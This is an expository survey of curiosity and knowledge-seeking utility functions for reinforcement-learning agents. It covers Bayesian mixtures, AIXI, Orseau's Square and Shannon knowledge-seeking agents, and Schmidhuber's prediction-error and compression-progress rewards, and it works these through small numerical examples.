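# Curiosity and Knowledge-Seeking as Utility Functions over Interaction Histories

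## Curiosity as a utility function on histories

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives observations and a numerical reward, and learns to maximize its total reward. Designers normally choose a reward that fits the task, such as points in a game or the distance a robot covers. Research on curiosity in machines starts instead from intrinsic rewards, which depend on what the agent's experience teaches it, such as how surprising an observation was, how much the agent's predictions improved, or how much it found out about its environment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "intrinsic" only for rewards that depend solely on what an agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden properties of the environment.

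Many practical systems add an intrinsic reward to a task reward to encourage exploration. The theoretical literature also studies agents that have no goal except exploration. In 2011 Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher to give it rewards and whose only aim is to explore its world. He placed it halfway between Solomonoff induction, an ideal method for predicting sequences, and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reward-maximising agent. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with software demonstrations of such agents, gives two attractions of the idea. First, the goal does not depend on an arbitrary reward signal, since "knowledge" is an objective quantity once one has fixed the possible environments and their starting probabilities. Second, the agent does not have to choose between exploring and exploiting what it already knows, because exploration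 is its only goal.

Stating such a goal exactly requires a record of what happened, a set of beliefs about what produced it, and a rule that turns the record into a number.

### Histories, environments and beliefs

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent chooses an action a from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation o from another finite set. The interaction history after t steps is the sequence

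h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ

and |h| = t is its length. A policy π is a rule for choosing the next action from the history; it may be random, in which case π(a | h) is the probability of action a. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability ν(o | ha) of the next observation, given the history so far and the action just taken. As Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, stress, the actions are choices, and an environment assigns them no probability. Multiplying the environment's probabilities along a history gives ν(h), the probability that these observations would follow if someone imposed these actions. Multiplying in the policy's probabilities as well gives the chance that this policy, in this environment, produces exactly this history.

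Both rules may depend on the entire past. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to what comes next (the Markov property), and often that the agent can always return to an earlier state. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) makes neither assumption. Its environments can include a door that locks permanently, or a machine that behaves differently after its thousandth use.

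The agent does not know which environment it faces. It has a countable class of candidates and a prior, a weight w(ν) for each candidate, with the weights summing to one. Its overall forecast is the Bayesian mixture ξ, which averages the candidates' forecasts by their current weights:

ξ(o | ha) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(o | ha)

Here w(ν | h) is the posterior, the weight of ν after the history h; before anything has happened it equals the prior. When the agent takes action a and sees o, Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

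w(ν | hao) = w(ν | h) · ν(o | ha) / ξ(o | ha)

A candidate gains weight if it gave the observation a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave the observation zero probability, its weight drops to zero permanently. A candidate that starts with zero weight also stays there, so the prior has to give some weight to every candidate one takes seriously. The standard results assume that the true environment is among the candidates. Like an environment, the mixture ξ turns a history and an action into probabilities for the next observation, so an agent can plan in ξ as if it were the world.

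AIXI uses the largest useful class of environments, which contains every computable one, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate. The prior weight of ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with 1/1024 of its weight. If the candidates are deterministic programs, AIXI learns by dropping each program as soon as its output contradicts the history, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes. No algorithm computes K, so nobody can run AIXI. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defends such ideals by arguing that only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which makes it useful for studying the best that computable agents could achieve. AIXI can stop exploring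 too early, and its mixture is strictly a semimeasure, a forecast whose probabilities may sum to less than one.

### Utility, value and horizon

A utility function u gives each history a number. A horizon function γ(t, k) says how much weight an agent choosing at time t puts on the utility of the history at time k. Ring and Orseau define a universal agent by these two functions, its prior, and its sets of actions and observations. With ξ as the forecast, the agent at history h sets t = |h| + 1 and takes the action a with the highest value Vₜ(ha), where

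Vₜ(ha) = Σ_o ξ(o | ha) · Vₜ(hao)

Vₜ(h) = γ(t, |h|) · u(h) + max_a Vₜ(ha)

The first equation averages over what the agent might see after an action. The second adds the weighted utility of the history just reached to the value of the best action from there. Alternating the two builds a tree of possible futures, in which the agent maximises over its own actions and averages over the environment's responses.

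Ordinary reward is one choice of u. Suppose each observation consists of a reward r and some other information, and u(h) is the last reward in the history, u(h) = r₍|h|₎. The recursion then adds up expected future rewards, and if the forecast is AIXI's mixture, the agent is AIXI. Aslanides, following Orseau, calls an agent with a general u a utility agent. The environment supplies a reward as part of an observation, while a utility function is part of the agent's definition and can depend on anything in the history, including the beliefs that the history implies.

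A reward-maximiser of this kind already seeks some information. Suppose the agent has two plays, and one machine always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with even odds. Playing the safe machine twice yields 1. If the agent tries the unknown machine first, it expects 0.5 from that play. Half the time it then knows where to get 1, and otherwise it returns to the safe machine for 0.5, so the second play is worth 0.75 and the total is 1.25. The recursion accounts for this because the forecasts deeper in the tree use the updated weights. But the agent values the information only for the reward it brings. With a single play left, both machines would be worth 0.5 and learning would add nothing, whereas under a curiosity objective what the agent learns would still have value in itself.

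The horizon function matters more for such objectives than it may seem. The simplest one gives weight 1 to every step up to some fixed distance m ahead and 0 beyond. Geometric discounting uses γ(t, k) = β^(k−t) with β below 1, so that weights shrink by a constant factor. With β = 0.9, everything from 29 steps ahead onwards makes up less than 5% of the total weight, so the agent's effective horizon at that tolerance, in Aslanides's terms, is 29. Ring and Orseau give their knowledge-seeking agent a third form, with weight 1 on the single date exactly m steps ahead and 0 on all others. This suits a utility that measures a running total, such as how much the agent has learned so far, because a sum over many dates would count the same learning repeatedly. But the target date moves forward with the agent, so a plan that was best for yesterday's target may not be best for today's. The agent doesn't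 account for this when planning, because t stays fixed inside the recursion, as if the target would never move. Geometric discounting avoids this conflict because the relative weight of two future dates never changes.

The agent's values must also be kept finite. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) does this by using utilities between 0 and 1 and discount weights with a finite sum. Hutter's introductory treatment gives the agent a finite lifetime, partly because total reward may have no limit as the lifetime grows. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize stepwise utilities by assigning a single number to a complete, possibly infinite, history. The discounted sum of rewards is one example. They prove that an optimal policy exists when the utility function is continuous, and they say their framework covers Orseau's knowledge-seeking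 agents.

Unlike a reward-maximiser, a curious agent uses its beliefs to calculate utility as well as to predict what will happen, because what counts as surprising or informative depends on what it expected. This affects the benchmark for its performance. The benchmark for a reward-maximiser is an agent that knows the true environment μ, obtained by replacing ξ with μ throughout. Doing the same to a curious agent would leave it nothing to learn, and so no utility to gain. Ring and Orseau therefore put μ only into the equation that averages over observations and leave the utility function unchanged. The resulting agent knows where the informative experiences are but still values them as an ignorant learner would.

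### Entropy and divergence

Two quantities from information theory do most of the work in curiosity objectives. The entropy of a probability distribution p measures how uncertain it is:

H(p) = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x)

with terms of probability zero counting as zero. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits: its flips are still uncertain, but on average a good deal less so. One can take the entropy of a forecast, which says how open the next observation is, or of the weights w(ν | h), which says how open the question of the true environment is. These are different quantities, and much of the disagreement between curiosity objectives comes from which of them an objective uses.

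The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution p departs from another distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

If an agent begins with equal weights on two environments and an observation changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence from the old belief to the new is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the distributions changes the result, in this case to about 0.74 bits. It would be infinite if the posterior gave weight to an environment that the prior ruled out, but Bayes' rule never gives weight to an environment whose prior weight is zero.

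### When a learner's own signal is a function of the history

Working curiosity systems look quite different from this formalism. Typically a neural network predicts the next observation, the agent's reward depends on the prediction error, and the network keeps training, so the same observation can produce a large reward early on and almost none later. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a review, notes that an intrinsic reward can depend on the learner's internal representations and its model of the environment as well as on the last transition. This raises the question of whether a reward computed from a changing network is a utility function on histories.

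A curiosity reward is a function of the history, provided that the history determines the predictor's state. This state, φₜ, may be the network's weights, a table of counts, or whatever else the reward uses. If φ₀ is given and a known training rule computes each new state from the old state, the last action and the last observation, then anyone with the history can compute φₜ by replaying the training from φ₀. Any reward that depends only on φₜ and the history is therefore a function u(h).

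Viteri and colleagues use a predictor simple enough to calculate by hand. There are four possible observations, and after t steps the predictor gives observation o the probability (N + 1)/(t + 4), where N is the number of times o has occurred in the history h. Seeing o next earns a reward of 1/√(N + 1), which is higher for rarer observations. If o has occurred three times in six steps, its probability is 4/10 and seeing it again earns 1/2, while an observation that has never occurred earns 1. The reward for an observation falls each time it recurs, but the function from histories to rewards stays the same.

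Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, based a method on the same observation. In standard algorithms, the part of the system that chooses actions does not receive φₜ, so the reward seems to change for no reason. They compare this to a reward that differs between odd and even time steps, which looks unstable only to an agent that cannot tell which kind of step it is on. Their method adds the statistics behind the bonus, such as visit counts, to the agent's observations. This makes the reward a fixed function of the enlarged input, and in their experiments exploration improved for several kinds of bonus.

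The same history can produce different curiosity rewards if the predictor is a network with random initial weights, trained on randomly drawn batches, because the network may end in different states. Fixing the random seed makes the reward depend only on the history, and so does averaging the reward over seeds. If the predictor also trains on the experience of other copies of the agent, the history has to include that experience too. The history must also cover the agent's whole lifetime, because a count that runs across several attempts at a task cannot be recovered from the latest attempt alone. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a trained reward network that takes the full lifetime history as input so that it can track how often the agent has visited a state.

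This does not imply that a system trained on the signal will maximise u. A learning algorithm may treat φₜ as fixed when it estimates the future, or fail to reach the maximum for ordinary reasons. Viteri and colleagues study the policies that maximise an objective exactly, whether or not any algorithm would find them, which is also the approach in the theory of knowledge-seeking agents.

### Three levers

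A very small environment is enough to distinguish the main objectives. At each step, the agent pulls one of three levers and observes a single bit.

The noise lever shows a fresh flip of a fair coin, and the agent knows that the coin is fair. The secret lever always shows the same bit, but the agent does not know at the start which bit it is and gives 0 and 1 even odds. The echo lever has a key for 0 and a key for 1 and returns whichever bit the agent typed, and the agent knows this rule too.

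There are two candidate environments, one for each value of the secret bit, and each has a prior weight of one half. They are identical except for the secret lever.

| Action | Chance of seeing 1 if the secret bit is 0 | Chance of seeing 1 if the secret bit is 1 | Mixture's chance of a 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the noise lever | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pull the secret lever | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
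| Type 0 on the echo lever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 1 on the echo lever | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent pulls the secret lever and sees 1, pulls the noise lever and sees 0, then types 1 on the echo lever and sees 1. The first observation moves all the weight to the second environment, and the other two leave the weights unchanged. The mixture assigns the three observations probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so ξ(h) = 1/4.

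At the start, the mixture's forecasts for the noise lever and the secret lever are identical. Hutter remarks that a probability in this setting can arise because the environment behaves at random or because the agent is unsure which deterministic environment it is in. The one half in the first row of the table comes entirely from randomness in the environment, and the one half in the second row comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty. A utility function that depends only on the forecast for the next observation cannot distinguish these two sources.

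Anyone proposing a curiosity objective has to answer five questions. Does the objective distinguish noise from ignorance, and so the noise lever from the secret lever? Does it give every history a definite number and every policy a finite expected value, even when the candidate environments include all computable ones? Does an agent that maximises it keep exploring as long as there is something left to learn? Can the agent produce the reward for itself by controlling its own observations, as the echo lever lets it do on a small scale? And which choice is optimal under the objective when an action would teach the agent something but permanently prevent it from learning other things?

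## The view that surprise is what to reward

The most direct way to make an agent curious is to reward it for observations it failed to predict. The agent can detect on its own that its forecast was wrong or unsure by comparing the forecast with what it observes. Jürgen Schmidhuber built this kind of reward into neural networks around 1990. Two decades later, Orseau adapted it to ideal agents like AIXI, and in environments without randomness his version measures how much the agent has learned.

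### Prediction error as a reward

When Schmidhuber wrote *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), several designs for neural control systems combined a learning controller, which chose actions, with a world model, which learned to predict the next input from the current input and action. Designers often trained the world model by letting the controller act at random. Schmidhuber objected that such methods waste training time on parts of the world that the model already predicts well. He restated a remedy from his 1990 dissertation, which was to reward the controller whenever the model's predictions did not match reality.

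Suppose the model predicts an input x̂ and the environment returns x, both of them lists of numbers. A common measure of the error is half the squared distance between them:

e = ½‖x − x̂‖²

The controller's reward increases with e, in the simplest case proportionally. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to bad predictions more likely. But the model trains on the same experience, so its predictions there usually improve and the reward falls. The controller then loses its incentive to repeat those actions and turns to parts of the environment that are still unpredictable. Schmidhuber called this boredom. For example, if an input is always 1, and the model first predicts 0.5 and then halves the gap between its prediction and the input on every visit, the reward is 0.125 on the first visit, about 0.031 on the second and about 0.008 on the third. The total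 reward stays below 0.17 no matter how many visits follow.

In Schmidhuber's first implementation, the model network had an extra output that learned to predict the network's own error. The controller was trained to activate that output, so it could steer toward situations where the predicted error was high.

Pathak, Agrawal, Efros and Darrell (2017) brought the idea to deep learning in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Their agents played video games from the screen image, and predicting every pixel of the next image would have been both difficult and mostly pointless. One network therefore turned each image o into a shorter list of features f(o), and another predicted the features of the next image from the current features and the action. The reward at step t was

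rₜ = (η/2) · ‖f̂ₜ − f(oₜ)‖²

where f̂ₜ stands for the predicted features, f(oₜ) for the features of the image that actually appeared, and η for a positive constant that sets the size of the reward. The features themselves came from a separate exercise, in which the system had to work out from two successive images which action the agent had taken between them. This favours features that reflect what the agent can affect over details such as leaves moving in the wind.

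Both rewards use a squared distance because the models behind them output a single best guess. A model that assigns probabilities to the possible observations allows a more general measure, the surprise −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual observation. An observation with probability 1 carries no surprise, one with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and one with probability 1/1024 carries ten. Squared error is a special case, because if the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width centered on the best guess, the surprise is a constant times the squared distance from that guess, plus another constant.

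Rewarding an agent for correct predictions encourages it to stay with what it can already predict, while rewarding it for errors gives it the opposite incentive. Ring and Orseau define an agent of the first kind, which gets a utility of 1 whenever the observation is the one it considered most likely and 0 otherwise. On the three levers, this agent could type 0 on the echo lever forever and get the maximum utility at every step. It would have no reason to pull the secret lever, where its first prediction has an even chance of being wrong.

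### An agent without a teacher

Orseau was motivated more by defining intelligence than by training neural networks. AIXI maximises reward, so someone or something has to supply it. Orseau called this source a "teacher", who defines the agent's tasks by deciding what to reward, and he concluded that AIXI is not a fully autonomous agent. In the 2014 journal version of his paper, he suggested that this also arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. Two copies of AIXI with identical priors may do entirely different things if their environments reward different things, and AIXI's definition doesn't specify which rewards are worth having.

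Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent needs no rewards from a teacher, but its designer still has to choose the prior, and the prior affects which observations surprise the agent. Relying on a designer is still importantly different from relying on a teacher, because the designer chooses the prior once, before the agent starts, and doesn't need to know anything about the particular environment the agent will meet.

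A second motive was AIXI's tendency to settle for a suboptimal policy once further exploration no longer seems worth the reward it would give up. A knowledge-seeker doesn't face this trade-off because its only goal is to explore. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that this unifies epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) and instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals), which philosophers usually keep separate.

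Orseau placed his knowledge-seeking agent halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence of symbols will continue, giving more weight to shorter programs that reproduce the sequence so far. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite a bound on its errors. If a predictor that knows the true source is expected to make E errors, Solomonoff induction is expected to make only E plus a term of the order of √E. But it has no influence over what comes next in the sequence. AIXI adds both actions and rewards. The knowledge-seeking agent adds only actions, so it acts as AIXI does, but to gain the knowledge that Solomonoff induction picks up passively.

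The actions matter because an agent can predict well and still know little about an interactive environment. Leike and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent with this prior eventually learns the value of the policy it follows, but generally doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. A perfect predictor paired with someone who only uses the echo lever will make no errors and never learn the secret bit.

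### Ruling out environments

Ring and Orseau give the agent's construction for deterministic environments, meaning those that return exactly one observation for each history and action. For such an environment, ν(h) has only two possible values. It is 1 if ν would have produced the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and 0 if ν would have produced something else at any point. The mixture's probability for the whole history therefore reduces to a sum of prior weights:

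ξ(h) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(h) = total prior weight of the environments consistent with h

Before the first action every candidate is consistent and ξ(h) is 1. Each new observation either leaves the sum unchanged or removes the weight of the candidates that it contradicts. Ring and Orseau set

u(h) = −ξ(h)

so that the agent maximises its utility by making the surviving weight as small as possible. Adding 1 gives 1 − ξ(h), the prior weight that the agent has eliminated so far, and leads to the same choices. With their horizon function, which counts utility only at a date m steps ahead, the agent aims to have eliminated as much as possible by that date and does not care when the eliminations take place.

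The agent cannot know in advance which observations it will get, so it has to maximise an expected value. Fix a policy and consider all the histories that it could produce by the target date. The agent expects history h with probability ξ(h), and h would give it a utility of −ξ(h). Seen from the start, the policy's value is therefore

−Σ_h ξ(h)²

which explains the name Square-KSA. A sum of squares is small when the total is split evenly into many parts, and large when one part contains nearly everything. The agent thus plans much as a good player of twenty questions does, choosing actions whose possible results would divide the surviving candidates into many small groups. An action with a result that all survivors agree on is worthless to it, just like a question to which the player already knows the answer.

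This works because in a deterministic setting an uncertain forecast always comes from ignorance, not noise. Aslanides points out that if every candidate gives each observation a probability of 0 or 1, the mixture can give an observation a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only when the agent is unsure which candidate is true. Some surviving candidates must then predict the observation and others not, so whichever observation arrives will eliminate at least one of them.

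### Four environments and two buttons

Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and pressing either one lights a lamp red, green or blue. Four candidate environments have equal prior weight, and in each, a given button always produces the same colour.

| Environment | Prior weight | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | red | red |
| B | 1/4 | red | green |
| C | 1/4 | blue | green |
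| D | 1/4 | blue | blue |

If the agent plans only one step ahead, it compares the buttons by the weight it expects each to eliminate. The left button splits the candidates into two pairs, so any result eliminates a weight of 1/2. The right button produces green with probability 1/2, which eliminates 1/2, and red or blue with probability 1/4 each, which leaves a single candidate and eliminates 3/4. Its expected elimination is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8. Under the formula, the left button has a value of −(1/4 + 1/4) = −1/2 and the right button −(1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16) = −3/8, so the agent presses the right button.

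Suppose the true environment is C. The agent presses the right button and the lamp turns green, which eliminates A and D, and ξ(h) drops from 1 to 1/2. The agent then presses the left button, since pressing the right one again would only produce green. The lamp turns blue, which eliminates B, and ξ(h) drops to 1/4. From then on the agent predicts every colour correctly, and nothing it does can change its utility.

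The value 1/4 is the prior weight of the true environment, which no observation can rule out. In a deterministic world with true environment μ, ξ(h) can never fall below w(μ), so the total surprise is limited. With AIXI's prior, w(μ) is 2^(−K(μ)). Ring and Orseau describe their agent under this prior as trying to maximise the Kolmogorov complexity of what it knows about its environment. As the agent rules out simple explanations, the remaining ones are increasingly complex, until none simpler than the truth still fits.

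### The Shannon version

Orseau's second utility function replaces the probability by its logarithm:

u(h) = −log₂ ξ(h)

This is the surprise of the whole history, in bits. Its expected value under a policy is −Σ_h ξ(h) log₂ ξ(h), the joint entropy of all observations up to the target date. Leike and Hutter use this entropy, conditional on what the agent has already seen, to define their entropy-seeking agent, or Shannon-KSA. In the lamp example, pressing the left button once is worth 1 bit, pressing the right button once is worth 1.5 bits, and pressing both is worth 2 bits, enough to single out one of four equally likely candidates.

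In deterministic environments, the surprise that the Shannon version rewards equals the change each observation makes in the agent's beliefs. When an observation o arrives, Bayes' rule divides the weight of every surviving candidate by ξ(o | ha). If that probability was 1/8, each survivor's weight becomes eight times as large. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one averages the logarithm of this factor over the survivors. Since the factor is the same for all of them, the divergence is −log₂ ξ(o | ha), which is the surprise of the observation. The agent can compute it from the single probability it had assigned to what it saw, without tracking individual candidates. This makes the objective attractive for practical systems, which usually have one predictive model and no list of weighted environments.

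Because ξ(h) never falls below w(μ), a Shannon agent in a deterministic environment can collect at most −log₂ w(μ) bits in total. If the shortest program for the environment is 100 bits long and the agent has AIXI's prior, the limit is 100 bits no matter what the agent does or how long it runs. The ideal agent's boredom therefore follows from Bayes' rule, whereas Schmidhuber's controllers became bored because their networks gradually improved. Orseau also proved that agents of this type are asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments under suitable horizon functions.

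The Square and Shannon utilities rank histories in the same order, since both rise as ξ(h) falls, but they can disagree about gambles. Aslanides observes that the two functions are nearly the same, apart from a constant, for probabilities between 0.5 and 1, and that they diverge sharply as the probability approaches zero. For example, one action might have two equally likely results, while another has one likely result at 75% and 25 rare results at 1% each. The first action has a Square value of −0.5 and the second −0.565, so a Square agent takes the first. The Shannon values are 1 bit and about 1.97 bits, so a Shannon agent takes the second. For the Square agent, an observation with a probability of 1% is hardly better than one with 5%, since little weight is left to eliminate in either case. The Shannon agent gets another 2.3 bits for the rarer observation, and its utility has no upper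 limit as observations become less probable.

### Whole histories and single steps

Each utility function has two versions in the literature. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, applies the functions to the probability of the entire history, as above. Aslanides's thesis applies them to the latest observation only, which gives −ξ(o | ha) for the Square agent and −log₂ ξ(o | ha) for the Shannon agent. In both works the agent maximises a discounted sum of these utilities over future steps.

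For the Shannon agent the choice often makes no difference. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its observations, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ ξ(h) = −Σ_k log₂ ξ(oₖ | a₁o₁…aₖ)

An agent that cares about the surprise of the whole history at one target date therefore acts like an agent that adds up the surprise of each step until then. The two versions also agree under geometric discounting. The whole-history utility counts a surprise at time k again at every later time, but this multiplies its weight β^(k−t) by 1 + β + β² + …, or 1/(1 − β), the same factor for every k. But with equal weights up to a fixed distance, the whole-history version counts early surprises more often than late ones, which gives the agent a reason to seek surprises sooner.

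The Square agent has no such identity to rely on, because a product of probabilities is not a sum. Suppose the agent with the two buttons will press each of them once and must choose the order. It will have identified the environment by the end either way, so the whole-history value is −1/4 for both orders. The per-step total, however, depends on the order. Starting with the left button yields −1/2 at each step, for a total of −1. Starting with the right button yields −3/8, followed by −1/2 if the lamp was green and −1 otherwise, for an average total of −9/8. The per-step agent therefore prefers to press the left button first, although the right one eliminates more weight immediately. It gets more from two moderately uncertain observations than from a very uncertain one followed by one that is often predictable. The whole-history version is the right one for a designer who wants −ξ to measure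 eliminated weight.

### Surprise on the three levers

The three levers from the introduction include a source of noise, so the deterministic case does not cover them. The table shows what an agent gets under each version for pulling the same lever ten times.

| Ten pulls of the same lever | Shannon surprise | Square utility of the whole history | Square utility summed over steps |
|---|---|---|---|
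| Noise lever | 10 bits | −1/1024 | −5 |
| Secret lever | 1 bit | −1/2 | −9.5 |
| Echo lever | 0 bits | −1 | −10 |

The echo lever has the lowest utility under both Square versions, and it is worth nothing to the Shannon agent, which knows beforehand which bit it will see. Orseau gave the same reason in the MIRI interview for thinking that a knowledge-seeker cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment. The argument he and Ring made about the delusion box rests on the same idea.

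The secret lever is worth one bit at the first pull and nothing afterwards, which is what one would want from a curiosity objective. But the noise lever is worth one bit at every pull. After ten pulls of it, both candidate environments still have a weight of one half each, even though ξ(h) is 1/1024, which in a deterministic setting would mean that the agent had eliminated all but about a thousandth of the prior weight. Those ten pulls earn 10 bits, the same as one pull of the secret lever and nine of the noise lever, so the Shannon agent has no reason to find out the secret. If the noise lever showed two coin flips at a time, the agent would have a reason to avoid the secret lever, because even its first pull would earn one bit less than a pull of the noise lever.

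Schmidhuber's original reward has the same fault. The best single guess for a fair coin is 0.5, and its error stays at 0.125 on every flip however long the model trains. An agent that maximises surprise may therefore watch noise forever and learn nothing from it. Schmidhuber raised this problem himself in 1991, and in the interview Orseau acknowledged that his own 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

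## The view that improvement is what to reward

To address the noise problem, Schmidhuber rewarded the controller for improvements in the model's predictions rather than for its errors. A model trained on coin flips keeps making errors but stops improving, so the controller soon gets no reward from the flips. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he admitted that his 1990 design had optimistically assumed that the model would improve wherever its error was high.

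Learning progress is the fall in a model's error when it learns. If e(φ, x) is the error that a model in state φ makes on data x, then an update from φ to φ′ brings a progress of

e(φ, x) − e(φ′, x)

In the earlier example, where the input is always 1, the first update lowers the model's error from 0.125 to about 0.031, so the progress is about 0.094. All later updates together can add at most the remaining 0.031. For a fair coin, the error never falls, so the progress is zero.

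This makes two opposite kinds of experience boring. An agent that always stays in the dark soon stops improving because it can already predict everything it will see, and an agent watching white noise never improves because it can't learn to predict any of it. Schmidhuber therefore rejects the idea behind the Shannon agent, that an observation is surprising just because it was improbable. He gives the example of choosing a song. One that the listener has just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm may seem like noise, so the best choice is an unfamiliar song whose patterns the listener can quickly learn.

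His two 1991 implementations approximated learning progress with additional neural networks. In one, a network estimated how reliable the model's predictions were, and the controller's reward was the change in that reliability. In the other, a network learned to forecast how the next training step would change the model's output, and the reward was the size of the forecast change. Noise changes a model in different directions, and these changes roughly cancel, so the forecast change shrinks towards zero. The drawback of using only the size of the change was that a predictable change for the worse would also have earned a reward.

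### Bits saved on the same history

Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of data compression. A model that assigns probability p to an observation can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean shorter codes. His favourite example is Newton's law of gravity, which takes little space to write down but greatly shortens records of falling objects.

Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs to describe the history h losslessly. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) counts both the bits that specify p and the bits that correct its wrong predictions. If only the corrections counted, a compressor could get a perfect score by storing the whole history.

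Write pₜ for the compressor at time t and hₜ for the history up to then. Compression progress is

r(t+1) = C(pₜ, hₜ₊₁) − C(pₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁)

The old compressor has learned only from the data up to time t, while the new one has also learned from the latest observation. Both encode the same history, including that observation, and the reward is the number of bits the new compressor saves.

For example, suppose an agent has seen the pattern 01101000 eight times in a row, for a total of 64 bits. Its description language has two formats, and the first bit of a description indicates which one follows. The raw format lists the data. The repeating format gives the period in 6 bits and then one copy of the pattern. The compressor uses only the raw format at first, and then it finds the period.

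| | Format | Period | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 bit | – | 64 bits | 65 bits |
| After | 1 bit | 6 bits | 8 bits | 15 bits |

The agent earns 50 bits for the discovery. If the pattern continues, the description stays at 15 bits and the agent earns nothing more. If one of the 64 bits had broken the pattern, the new description would have needed at least 6 more bits to specify that bit's position.

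The size of the reward depends on when the compressor finds the period. The discovery would have saved 2 bits after 16 observations and 626 bits after 640, although the agent would have learned the same rule in both cases. Compression progress measures how much shorter the stored record becomes, not how much the agent has learned about its environment. Schmidhuber's framework also allows the controller's actions to trigger learning, so without discounting, the controller would have a reason to accumulate data before looking for the pattern.

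Using the same history for both compressors matters because otherwise the reward would depend on which data happened to arrive. If each compressor encoded only the history of its own time, one more coin flip would add a bit to the description and reduce the agent's reward by a bit, although its compressor had not become worse. Averaging over observations would not help, because an agent that flipped a coin 100 times and then used the echo lever 100 times would lower its average from 1 bit per observation to 0.5 with the same compressor throughout. Testing on the full history also penalizes forgetting, because a compressor that handles recent data better but older data worse earns a reward only if the total description gets shorter.

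But the history keeps growing, so successive rewards compare compressors on different data, and their sum need not equal any overall improvement. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, avoid this by scoring every version of the model on one fixed test distribution, which the agent can neither see nor influence. If E(θ) is the average loss of model θ on this test, the rewards add up to

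Σₜ [E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)] = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

because all the intermediate terms cancel. The agent can never collect more than its net improvement. Pure noise can still earn it something at the start, but only until the model's loss reaches the entropy of the noise.

The cancellation requires negative rewards. If the designer replaces them with zero, a model that alternates between a good state and a bad one earns a reward each time it recovers. The cancellation also requires a test that the agent does not choose. When Mittal and Gupta scored progress on the agent's own stream of data, the score overstated progress on the hidden test by a factor of about 40. And the test has to stay hidden. A model that trained directly on a test set of 24 examples lowered its loss on them by 2.39, but its loss on fresh examples rose by 1.50.

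However, a hidden test is a large departure from Schmidhuber's proposal, in which the reward depends only on the agent's own history and compressor. Someone outside the agent has to choose the test, and that person decides what is worth learning, much like the teacher Orseau wanted to do without.

### The learner and the controller

In Schmidhuber's design, the compressor's learning algorithm and a controller run in parallel. The algorithm measures how well the current compressor encodes the history stored so far, looks for a better compressor, and measures that one on the same history. It sends the difference between the two measurements as a reward to the controller, which learns from it as it did from prediction errors in the 1990 design.

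The separation lets a designer specify the goal without specifying how to reach it. The compressor doesn't have to plan how to find interesting data. The controller only has to learn which actions tend to be followed by better compression, and can do so without a theory of what makes data compressible. Schmidhuber suggests that some of the compression could take place while the agent "sleeps", but a reward may arrive long after the actions that made it possible, which makes it harder for the controller to learn which actions led to it.

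Schmidhuber argues that a controller can learn from these rewards even though the reward for any particular discovery disappears once the compressor has made it. His example is an environment full of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains white noise. No box is worth opening twice, but the controller can learn to open the next unopened red box, and that policy keeps working. In general, the controller has to predict when a source of progress will run out, so Schmidhuber wants it to observe the compressor's current state. Creus Castanyer and colleagues added the same kind of information to their agents' observations.

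### What the score depends on

In the example of the repeating pattern, the agent earned 50 bits because its description language had a format for repetition. Without that format the description would have stayed at 65 bits, and the agent would have earned nothing from the same observations.

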